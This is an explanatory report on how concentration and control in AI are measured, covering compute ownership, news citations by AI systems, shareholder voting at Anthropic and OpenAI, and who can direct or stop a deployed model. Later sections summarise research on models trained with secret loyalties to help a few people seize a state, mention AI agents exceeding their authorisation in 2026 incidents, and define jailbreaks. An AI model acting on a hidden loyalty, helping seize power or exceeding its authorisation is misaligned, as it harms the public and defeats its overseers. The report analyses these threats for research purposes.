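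At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, or five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's share adds about 625 to the HHI, and Meta's share of roughly a tenth adds about 100. No matter how the rest of the 71 per cent is split among the other three, the five companies together add between about 1,150 and 1,500. Compute ownership therefore seems to be below the merger threshold when measured by company. When measured by country, the HHI is at least 5,041 (71²), because all five companies are American.

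Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute, far less than US companies. This figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could add the millions of chips needed to close most of the gap. Yet Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, slightly more than US organisations did.

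Developers and owners are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own hardly any of the hardware they use, barely appear. The companion estimates of use, for December 2025, give a different ranking:

| Developer | Compute used, H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|
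| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | Mostly its own |

OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the intervals overlap so much that it is uncertain which of the two ranked first. Google's position depends on whether one counts the whole company's five million or only the division that builds frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic.

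The HHI depends heavily on how the market is defined. If the market is these five developers, their median shares give an HHI of about 2,220, which is highly concentrated by the US standard. If it is all the AI compute in operation, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100-equivalents, the same five contribute only about 325 points to the HHI. Much of the remaining compute runs other companies' models, open-weight models and the programs that choose what people see on social media. The 16 million figure is uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to go into service. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch AI assumed a delay of three months. If the delay is six months, the total falls to about 12 million and every share rises by a third.

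It is also hard to decide which company is using a given machine. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control over those machines. Counting those machines as OpenAI's would raise its total by around 25 per cent.

Stead and Hobbs write that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. Epoch AI's data don't support this. In those data, the three companies hold 71 per cent together with Meta and Oracle, and subtracting Meta's tenth leaves about 61 per cent, which still includes Oracle's share. The claim may have come from figures for cloud computing in general, which includes ordinary websites and company databases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same three companies two-thirds of that market, as do Kim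 and Widder (2025). Akimitsu's paper uses an estimate from the analysts Synergy Research Group of 63 per cent of cloud infrastructure in 2025. Another Synergy figure, in CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half*, covers large data centres of all kinds. Alternatively, Stead and Hobbs may have got the number of companies wrong, because one of Epoch AI's summaries gives about two-thirds of the world's compute to five companies.

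### Concentration in what AI systems cite

The same index can describe not only inputs such as chips and models but also what AI systems show people. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, a 2026 study by Carragher and Kathleen Carley, applies it to the news outlets that AI systems cite.

The researchers used Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata, to find the owners of 9,761 news websites, and combined these with estimates of each site's traffic. They treated all the outlets a state controls as having one owner. They then calculated an HHI of news traffic for 77 countries. The number of owners was a poor guide to concentration. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners and an HHI of 1,877, of which the BBC's 40 per cent share of traffic accounts for 1,600. Turkey has only 26 identified owners but a lower HHI of 1,360.

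They then obtained counts of how often five AI systems (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and the AI Overviews in Google's search results) cited each outlet when answering a large set of common questions. For each country and system, they compared the HHI of citations with the HHI of traffic to the same outlets. Citations were more concentrated than traffic for every system. Across 76 countries, the median ratio of citation HHI to traffic HHI ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Grouping outlets by owner reduced the median ratios to between 1.11 and 1.79, in the 54 or so countries with enough data.

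The systems also tended to cite the same outlets. The median rank correlation between two systems' citations was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. If traffic alone explained the similarity, the correlation would have been about 0.26. The outlet that AI systems cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of the 76 countries.

Some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer cites only a few sources and a small sample looks concentrated by chance. Ten citations drawn at random from a hundred equal outlets would give an average HHI of about 1,090, compared with 100 for the full set. The questions were in English and weighted towards the United States, and only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites had a known owner. A second dataset, from a site where people compare AI search tools, showed the same pattern but covered few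 countries.

In that second dataset, when people in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Carragher describes this as a preference for state media, but state outlets' share of citations almost matched their share of traffic (a ratio of 1.01), while commercial outlets' share of citations was well below their share of traffic (0.61). Russia and China account for most of the difference between languages. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did.

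The study also estimates that the HHI of US news by owner would rise by 33.3 per cent if all the traffic that news sites get from ordinary search were redistributed in proportion to AI Overviews' citations. By comparison, Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raises it by 9.9 per cent. The first figure depends on an extreme assumption, since people click on only about one AI citation in twenty and nobody has shown that traffic follows citations. Even so, it suggests that Google has more power here than the newspapers Gemini cites. A newspaper with a large share of those citations has gained at least a chance of readers' attention, but Google controls how Gemini chooses its sources.

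### From concentration to power

Economists have long warned against reading power directly from an index like the HHI. In Akimitsu's summary, Carl Shapiro argued in 2019 that a national figure may not correspond to any real market, and that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers. One has to find out why it rose in each market. In the same year, Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against reviving an older school of economics that inferred market power from concentration. Where the market's boundaries are drawn can also reverse the measured trend. One study that Akimitsu cites found that US markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally.

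Akimitsu replies that the supply-chain steps in the paper are narrow enough to avoid this problem. A chip maker that needs EUV lithography can't use something else, so ASML's 100 per cent share reflects a real bottleneck rather than an arbitrary market definition. This answers the objection about boundaries well, at least for steps where engineers agree that no substitute exists. But almost any specialist looks like a monopolist if the market is defined narrowly enough, so the lack of substitutes has to be shown with separate evidence. The reply also leaves the other objections unanswered. Akimitsu concedes that a high share does not necessarily let a company raise its prices if rivals can enter easily or its customers are powerful. For a cheap material such as gallium, the main danger is losing the supply, not paying more for it.

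Some evidence links concentration to power. Carragher compared concentration indices for news with a survey in which journalists rated how much their owners influenced their work. Across 55 countries, journalists reported more influence where ownership was more concentrated. The HHI, with a rank correlation of 0.32, was no better a guide to this influence than the largest owner's share, at 0.36. The correlation for the top-four ratio was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance. These correlations are modest and don't show what caused the influence, but few other studies have checked a concentration index against reports from the people affected.

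Some obstacles have no holder whose share can be measured. A new US power station typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, and Akimitsu gives electricity no HHI because no company's share explains the delay. Whoever can speed up approvals may have considerable power over where data centres go, but would not appear in any table of shares.

Market shares also don't show who depends on whom. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country that once traded with two partners and now relies on one, while the overall totals hardly change. The same could happen with compute. Suppose two cloud hosts each have half the market, which gives an HHI of 5,000, and their only customers are two developers of equal size. If each developer splits its work evenly between the hosts and can switch quickly, neither host can stop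 it alone. If each developer instead puts all its work with a different host and would need months to move, the HHI is still 5,000, but either host can shut one developer down.

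## Tracing shareholdings to votes and corporate control

A large shareholding does not always bring control. The investment fund in the surgery's case had 40 per cent of a company and no say in running it. An HHI can be calculated for a developer's owners, because shareholdings add up to 100 per cent just as market shares do, but it does not show who controls the developer. To find out who controls a company's decisions, a researcher lists its holders, separates their votes from their claims on profits and traces each holder to whoever controls it. Finally, the researcher adds rights to appoint directors and contractual rights to block decisions, which may belong to someone who owns no shares.

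### Votes and claims on profits

The list of holders is usually incomplete. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its prospectus identified only two large outside holders, Amazon and Google. Investors with less than 5 per cent go unnamed unless they are selling in the offering (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic IPO*). Press reports identify some of the others, such as the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, with a stake of about $17 billion. OpenAI has disclosed less. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it submitted a draft prospectus to the US regulator in June 2026, but the submission was confidential.

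The gap between a shareholder's votes and their claim on profits is easiest to see in companies with dual-class shares. At Meta, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, with the same claim on profits. In early 2025 there were roughly 2.2 billion Class A shares and 340 million Class B shares, and Mark Zuckerberg held nearly all of Class B. He therefore owned about 13 per cent of the company (340 ÷ 2,540) but held about 61 per cent of the votes (3,400 ÷ 5,600). That is enough to win any ordinary vote alone, though other shareholders can still embarrass him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted for years when activist shareholders tried to raise child safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns.

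Alphabet, Google's parent, has a similar structure. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes, but neither has a majority alone, so whether Alphabet has a controlling shareholder depends on whether they vote together.

A share's vote can also belong to someone other than its owner. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes shares that belong to two charities. A researcher who recorded only ownership would attribute those votes to the charities.

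### Following ownership chains

Companies often own other companies. Suppose a family owns 60 per cent of a holding company, the holding company owns 60 per cent of an AI developer, and an outside investor owns the developer's other 40 per cent. Suppose also that every share carries one vote.

The family's claim on the developer's profits is the product of the stakes along the chain, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The outside investor has a bigger claim, at 40 per cent. But the family can choose the holding company's directors, who cast 60 per cent of the votes at the developer, so the family wins every ordinary vote there. The gap between control and profit share widens in longer chains. With three links of 51 per cent each, the family would decide every ordinary vote while receiving only 13 per cent of the profits.

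In 1999, the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer popularised a method for tracing *ultimate control*. The researcher follows the votes upwards from a company until reaching a holder that nobody else controls, such as a family or a state. A link counts as control if it carries more than a set share of the votes, 20 per cent in their main test. They applied the method to the largest listed companies in 27 rich economies. Except where the law protected small shareholders well, they found few companies without a controlling owner, and the owner was typically a family or the state.

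The cut-off of 20 per cent is set well below half because many small shareholders don't vote. A holder with 21 per cent has a majority alone if less than 42 per cent of the votes are cast. The same holder may not be able to decide any vote if turnout is high or another holder has 30 per cent, so any fixed cut-off will misclassify some companies.

The method also reveals little about the people in the middle of a chain. Abeltino and colleagues distinguish *ultimate controllers*, who make the final decisions at the top, from *intermediary power*, the influence of those who pass control along the chain. If the family in the example is a dozen cousins who never read the accounts, the holding company's managers may in practice decide how to vote at the developer. Fund managers raise the same problem on a larger scale. Each saver in an index fund owns a tiny part of the companies it buys. A researcher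 who traced the shares to these savers would conclude that nobody controlled the shares, although one fund manager casts all their votes.

Network measures can identify such intermediaries. *Betweenness centrality*, one of the measures that Abeltino and colleagues review, counts how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others. A later version, *flow betweenness*, also includes longer routes and limits the flow along each route to the size of its weakest link. The holding company would score highly on both, because everything the family does at the developer passes through it. But because these measures use only the pattern and size of the links, they treat stakes of 49 and 51 per cent as almost identical, even though a shareholder with 51 per cent wins every vote and one with 49 per cent may win none.

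### The global network of ownership

In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) traced ownership chains across the world economy. They began with some 43,000 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and added the companies' shareholders and subsidiaries. They then estimated how much corporate value each shareholder controlled, directly or through other companies.

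The network was shaped like a bow tie. The knot was a small core of companies that owned parts of one another. On one side were shareholders with stakes in the core, and on the other were the many companies the core owned. Control was much more concentrated than ownership. A group of 147 companies in the core, most of them financial institutions, held nearly 40 per cent of the control over the value of all the transnational corporations, and 737 holders had 80 per cent. Vitali and her colleagues concluded that the core could be seen as an economic "super-entity".

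That phrase suggests a group that acts together, which is the weakest part of the argument. Ownership links show that the core's members could affect one another, but not that they coordinated. Many members were also banks and fund managers holding shares for clients. Some vote those shares as they like, some follow the client's instructions, and some buy and sell too often to care about a company's policy. The calculation infers control from shareholdings by rule, so it does not distinguish between these cases. A place in the core also did not guarantee lasting power. Lehman Brothers was a member in the 2007 data and went bankrupt the next year.

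The finding that control is more concentrated than ownership holds despite these objections, because it follows from how majorities work along a chain of shareholdings. How much it matters for AI depends on the company. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have ordinary shares with one vote each and no majority holder, so a few big fund managers may decide a contested resolution. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote the same fund managers even if they vote together.

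A chain of shareholdings may also end at a share without votes. Page and Brin can direct Alphabet, which owns Google, which owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic. These holdings give them a claim on Anthropic's profits, but their voting control does not extend to Anthropic because Google's shares in it carry no vote on general matters.

### Counting when a vote is decisive

Even when every share carries one vote, a holder's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. Suppose three investors hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company, and any resolution needs more than half the votes. The HHI of their holdings is 49² + 49² + 2² = 4,806, and the two large investors account for almost all of it. Yet no investor can pass a resolution alone and any two can pass one together, so the investor with 2 per cent is as useful an ally as either of the others.

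Two indices capture this by counting how often each holder is a *pivotal voter*, one whose switch turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the first in 1954. The *Shapley-Shubik index* imagines the holders joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and credits whoever takes the total past the winning line:

Shapley-Shubik index of holder i = (orders in which i is pivotal) ÷ (all possible orders)

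The investors, A, B and C, hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent. They can join in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. In every order, the second investor takes the total past 50 per cent. Each investor comes second in two of the six orders, so each scores one third.

The *Banzhaf index* ignores the order. The researcher lists every winning coalition and counts the members whose departure would make it lose:

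| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98% | A, B |
| A and C | 51% | A, C |
| B and C | 51% | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100% | Nobody |

Each investor has two of the six decisive memberships, so each again scores one third. The two indices can give different scores. If the holdings were 50, 49 and 1 per cent, the Shapley-Shubik scores would be 67, 17 and 17 per cent, and the Banzhaf scores would be 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

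A small trade can change the scores completely. If A buys 2 per cent of the shares from B, the holdings become 51, 47 and 2 per cent. A now wins every vote alone and scores 1 on both indices, while B and C score zero. The HHI rises by only eight points, from 4,806 to 4,814.

Both indices use only shareholdings and a voting rule, but they are counterfactual measures, because calling C pivotal means that the result would have been different if C had voted the other way. They therefore belong partly to the second family of measures.

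The main objection to these indices is that their weights ignore shareholders' interests and relationships. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every order as equally likely, and the Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each investor voted by coin toss. But C decides every vote if A and B always oppose each other, and none if they always vote together.

If A and B agree with probability p, C is decisive with probability 1 − p. If all three vote by coin toss, p is a half and C is decisive in half of all votes. If A and B instead agree nine times in ten and C still votes at random, C is decisive in one vote in ten. A and B are each still decisive in half. Scaled to add up to 100, the scores change from 33 each to about 45 for A, 45 for B and 9 for C.

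Defenders of the indices reply that equal weights are deliberate, because the indices are supposed to measure the power that a set of rules gives each position before anyone knows who will occupy it or what they will want. This is useful for judging a new share structure, since the rules will still apply if the current holders sell. Defenders also reply that weights based on past votes mix power with preferences. C did not lose any rights when the sisters started to agree, and could become decisive again if they disagree. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps predict who will decide next month's resolution. That requires evidence of how the holders actually vote. The researcher should report the result based on this evidence beside the equal-weights figure, so that readers can see how much depends on the sisters.

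### Anthropic: founders, trustees and partners

Anthropic's structure puts every one of these steps to work. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, sets out five classes of share and calls the arrangement novel. With later details from Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the classes are as follows:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
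| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | None | One share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

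Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent, so together they have a claim on more than a quarter of its profits but no general votes. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon's stake would be 23.8 per cent if it converted all its convertible notes (loans it can exchange for shares), but it kept an ownership cap in place. Rijo gives the cap as 12 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a 14.6 per cent holding unless the cap applies to a different count of shares. Amazon's new shares would be in Class N, so a larger stake would not give it more votes.

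Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. Those votes would dilute only the other Class A shareholders, because the founders' Class F shares keep 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many Class A shares exist.

Both power indices give the Class F share a score of 1 on ordinary matters and every Class A shareholder a score of zero, although the two classes' votes differ by only 0.2 percentage points. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. The same outlet lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders, or roughly 13 per cent of the company, counting some stock options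 and the shares that Amodei votes for others. Four founders with a claim on about 7 per cent of the profits can therefore outvote all the public shareholders.

SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. The Straits Times describes that sale as concentrating power in Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it over seven people. The size of this difference depends on how often the seven disagree, because they amount to one actor if they always vote alike. The newspaper describes them as a united group since they left OpenAI in 2020.

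The founders' majority elects three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, although one of those four seats needs additional approval. A researcher who traced control only through general votes would stop at Founder LLC and miss the Trust, because its Class T share carries no general votes and no claim on profits. The Trust has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. One place was empty when the company filed its final prospectus, so any three of the four trustees in office could choose most of the board. The chain of control ends with the trustees, who also choose new trustees after giving notice to a committee of the board.

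How much power this gives the Trust depends partly on whether its four directors vote as a bloc. If they do, they win every board vote and together score 1 on the index. If the four vote independently, each of the seven directors scores one seventh. The Trust can remove its directors, which encourages them to listen to it. But directors owe their duties to the company, and the Trust doesn't run the company from day to day.

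The Trust's position may also be less secure than a majority of seats suggests. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If this one commentator's reading of a long legal document is correct, the Trust governs only as long as those two groups do not unite against it. Thezvi also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. At that point the Class F share disappears, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a structure companies once used to slow down hostile takeovers. Estimates of who controls Anthropic in 2027 and in 2040 could therefore differ even if no clause changes.

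### Vetoes in contracts

Amazon and Google also supply and lend to Anthropic, and these contracts can give them influence that their shares do not. Zinner lists rights over when Anthropic may draw on promised finance, which equipment deliveries trigger a payment, and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic misses them, Google can withhold the money and so block any plan that depends on it.

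The strength of such a veto depends on how much money the company has from other sources. Before the share offering, Anthropic could still ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google then bought $10 billion of shares, which counted towards its commitment and left $10 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, and Zinner gives about $117 billion as the amount it expected to keep from the sale of shares. Google's remaining $10 billion is about 4 per cent of the two sums combined. Withholding it would be a nuisance, although Anthropic has also promised to spend around $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights doesn't show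 that a supplier has ever used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is a clearer case. Microsoft held two rights that would not have appeared in a list of shareholders. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise in 2025, and the two negotiated for months before they agreed. Microsoft also had the right to be offered OpenAI's compute contracts before anyone else, which it gave up as part of the agreement.

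### OpenAI: the foundation and its partners

The reorganisation of October 2025 turned OpenAI's business into OpenAI Group, a company that can sell ordinary shares, and kept the non-profit OpenAI Foundation in control. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent immediately afterwards, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The Foundation had about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47. Those figures predate March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, so the buyers received about 14 per cent of the company. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares and nothing else changed, its stake fell to about 23 per cent.

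If each of the three original groups had voted as a bloc on an ordinary resolution, any two would have formed a majority, so each would have scored one third, just like the investors with 49, 49 and 2 per cent. But the Foundation has a special right to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors, and to remove them at any time, without such a vote. For that decision, the Foundation scores 1 and Microsoft scores zero, and the scores would be the same even if the Foundation held 5 per cent of the shares.

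Corporate control at OpenAI therefore depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. At first, nearly all its members were also directors of the company, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The Foundation can legally overrule the company, but for that to happen, many of the same people would have to change their minds.

### Five days in November 2023

A formal right to decide is worth less if others can quickly undo the decision. OpenAI faced a test of this in 2023, when its non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed some $13 billion to the business but had no vote or seat on the board.

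The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. On Friday 17 November, the other four dismissed Altman. Four is the smallest majority of six, so each of the four was pivotal in the Banzhaf sense. If Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had sided with Altman, the vote would have been tied and Altman would have kept his job.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

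Anyone who had measured formal control the week before Altman's dismissal would have ranked the board first and given the employees and Microsoft zero. That ranking would have correctly shown that the board could dismiss him, but wrongly implied that it could keep him out. *Effective control*, the ability to make a decision hold, depended on staff whom the board could not order to stay, and without most of them the directors would have had little left to run.

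Microsoft's share of this power is harder to determine. Its offer made the employees' threat to leave more convincing, because they could move together and have the compute to continue their work. But the offer would have achieved little if the employees had been content to stay. Microsoft and the employees could each probably have blocked the outcome by choosing differently, so a counterfactual measure attributes influence to both, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. The employees also had a financial motive, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

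The board's defeat was partial. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, stayed on, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. The directors had also given the public and the staff little explanation for the dismissal, and a better-prepared board might have kept enough support to survive. One episode can't show how often formal control fails, and the people involved have since had time to plan for another dispute.

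The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's Trust. The directors it elects could outvote the other three and replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did, but nobody knows whether the founders and employees would accept the decision.

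## Establishing who can direct, restrict or stop a system

Researchers have to measure operational control separately from votes, by mapping who holds each power to direct, restrict or stop a system. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it needs engineers with the right access to change the rules in the company's model, and a cloud host or a government may still be able to switch the model off.

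### Mapping the powers over one system

The map should cover a single deployed system, because different people can control different versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two systems, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that were both released on 9 June 2026 and share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A single map of who controls "Claude" would miss these differences in access and safeguards.

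The researcher considers eight powers over the chosen system: to train the model, set its behavioural rules, hold its weights (its parameters), grant access, remove safeguards, see how people use it, suspend the service, and compel any of these by law. For each power, the researcher records who can use it alone, whose consent anyone else would need, and who would notice its use. Notice matters because people can't resist what they don't know about. Customers will notice within minutes if an engineer suspends the service, but an engineer who copies the weights may never be caught.

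Most entries in the table come from contracts, statutes and the developer's own policies. Past incidents are better evidence where they exist, since a contract can grant a right that nobody has the technical means to use. The table is for a typical developer that keeps its weights private and runs its model on rented machines, though real contracts vary.

| Power | Developer | Cloud host | Business customer | User | Government | Who would notice |
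|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Alone | No | No | No | No | The host sees busy machines |
| Set behavioural rules | Alone | No | Within the developer's limits | Within both sets of limits | Needs the developer's consent or a legal order | Users, if answers change visibly |
| Hold the weights | Alone | Stores them; needs consent to use them | No | No | Needs consent or a legal order | Perhaps nobody, if someone copies them |
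| Grant access | Alone | Needs the developer's consent | To its own staff and customers | No | Can require a licence | Anyone turned away |
| Remove safeguards | Alone | No | Needs the developer's consent | Only with a jailbreak | Needs consent or a legal order | A few of the developer's staff |
| See usage | Alone, within its contracts | Traffic; content only if contracts allow | Its own staff's use | Own use only | Needs consent or a legal order | Usually nobody outside |
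| Suspend service | Alone | Alone, on its own machines | For its own staff and customers | Can only stop using it | By ordering the developer or host to do it | Every user, at once |
| Compel by law | No | Can sue over its contract | Can sue over its contract | Can sue | Alone, unless a court objects | The recipient; others if the order is public |

A *jailbreak* is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. If the developer releases the weights, most of the entries in the table change, because anyone with enough machines can then retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. The developer can also no longer suspend it.

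"Alone" in the developer's column doesn't show how many people within the company must act together. The researcher should replace it with the smallest group of people who could take the action. If forty engineers can change a model's rules, but each change needs a second engineer's approval, the smallest group is two. If the head of infrastructure can waive the approval in an emergency, the smallest group is one, and the map should name that position. The entry may also overstate the developer's control. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorisation, which shows that a system's formal operator may lack control of it.

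### Exclusive access and loyal systems

Ownership is a poor guide to who belongs in that smallest group. A chief executive with 1 per cent of the shares may be able to order a copy of the model without safeguards, while a fund with 40 per cent may not know that the copy exists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that such control could one day let a few people seize a state.

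Davidson and his colleagues, like Stead and Hobbs, start from the prospect that AI could replace the soldiers and officials rulers have always needed. They worry that such AI could be made to serve particular people in two ways. A head of state could openly demand military systems that obey him personally. Or a company's chief executive could have a secret loyalty trained into a model, which would behave normally inside an army or a ministry until the time came to use that loyalty. *AI-enabled coups* points out that controlling part of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

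Their third worry is exclusive access, in which only senior people at a developer or in a government can use systems with superhuman skill in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This would make the other two dangers worse. A chief executive could use the strongest system to hide a loyalty that nobody else's tools could find, and a head of state could ask it which of the army's systems would go along with a coup.

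The argument raises further questions about the developer's column that a shareholder register would not answer. How many people can use the most capable internal model without safeguards? Do their sessions leave records, and does anyone outside the group read them? How far ahead is that model of anything outsiders can use?

There are good reasons to doubt the argument as a forecast. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, and competition between developers could keep any lead small. A secret loyalty would have to survive retraining and testing by staff who did not know about it. Someone planning a coup would have to rely on a system to do exactly as intended in a situation that nobody could rehearse. They would also still face armed human soldiers, at least until machines replace most of them.

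The remedies also carry risks. Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several independent parties. They want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. But each additional party with access to a dangerous system might misuse or leak it. These objections are reasons to think an AI-enabled coup is less likely, but inside access is still just as worth recording, since the same few people could also abuse it in smaller ways.

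### What a model's refusal shows

People trying to grab power would have a harder time if AI models refused to help them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models refuse, using 576 requests in English divided equally among three kinds. In *self-empowerment*, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In *disempowerment*, the user wants someone else to lose power but gains none. In *power grabbing*, the user takes power from someone else. The benchmark also includes 192 control requests that shift no power but that models often decline, such as requests for dark fiction.

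The requests covered settings from the workplace to diplomacy, and the party affected could be an individual, a group or a whole society. None mentioned how the user planned to achieve the goal, and the researchers excluded illegal means. They put each request once to each of 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. They collected 495,936 responses, including those to the translations and variants. Another model classified each response, counting it as a refusal only if nothing in it significantly advanced the user's goal. On a sample of 60 responses, its classifications matched the majority view of human judges 88 per cent of the time.

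| Kind of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. Power grabbing combines the other two, but the models' refusal rate for it was 6 percentage points higher than the sum of their rates for the other two, so the combination itself seems to make refusal more likely. The models refused 13.8 per cent of attempts to take power from an individual. They refused 41.3 per cent of attempts to take it from a society and gave at least some help with the rest.

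The user's identity made less difference than one might expect. Some requests described the user as a newcomer and others as already dominant. Martorell and colleagues found that this had no clear effect within any one kind of request, although refusals rose slightly with the user's standing when they pooled all three kinds. The models were somewhat more likely to help foreigners take power from Americans than the reverse. When users said they were AI agents, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of power-shifting request, though an agent could presumably avoid this by claiming to be human.

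The range of refusal rates across models is a better guide than the averages to how much refusals limit users. Models refused between 1.0 and 35.1 per cent of the power-shifting requests, and a user who is refused by one model can try another. Users can also argue with a refusal, which a test of single messages can't capture. Some refusals may have little to do with power, because the models that refused more power-shifting requests also tended to refuse more of the control requests.

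PowerBench provides almost no evidence about limits on the operator, because every request came from an ordinary user and the model's only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Those requests test the user's column of the table. The developer can rewrite the instruction, retrain the model or use a version without the safeguards, so a model that refused every power grab by a user might still help its developer's chief executive with all of them. Consistent refusal is also some evidence that the developer controls what users can do.

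A researcher could adapt the test to look for loyalty by filling the dataset's slots for the nationality of the user and of the affected party with the names of a company's executives or a country's ministers. A model that helped one of them far more than the rest would be worth investigating. But the test would miss a loyalty triggered only by a secret phrase, so an auditor would also need access to the weights and training records.

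### Anthropic and the Department of War

Two disputes in 2026 show how the developer's and government's columns relate when the developer and the government disagree. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the dispute arose when Anthropic declined to remove two restrictions on Claude, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance of American citizens.

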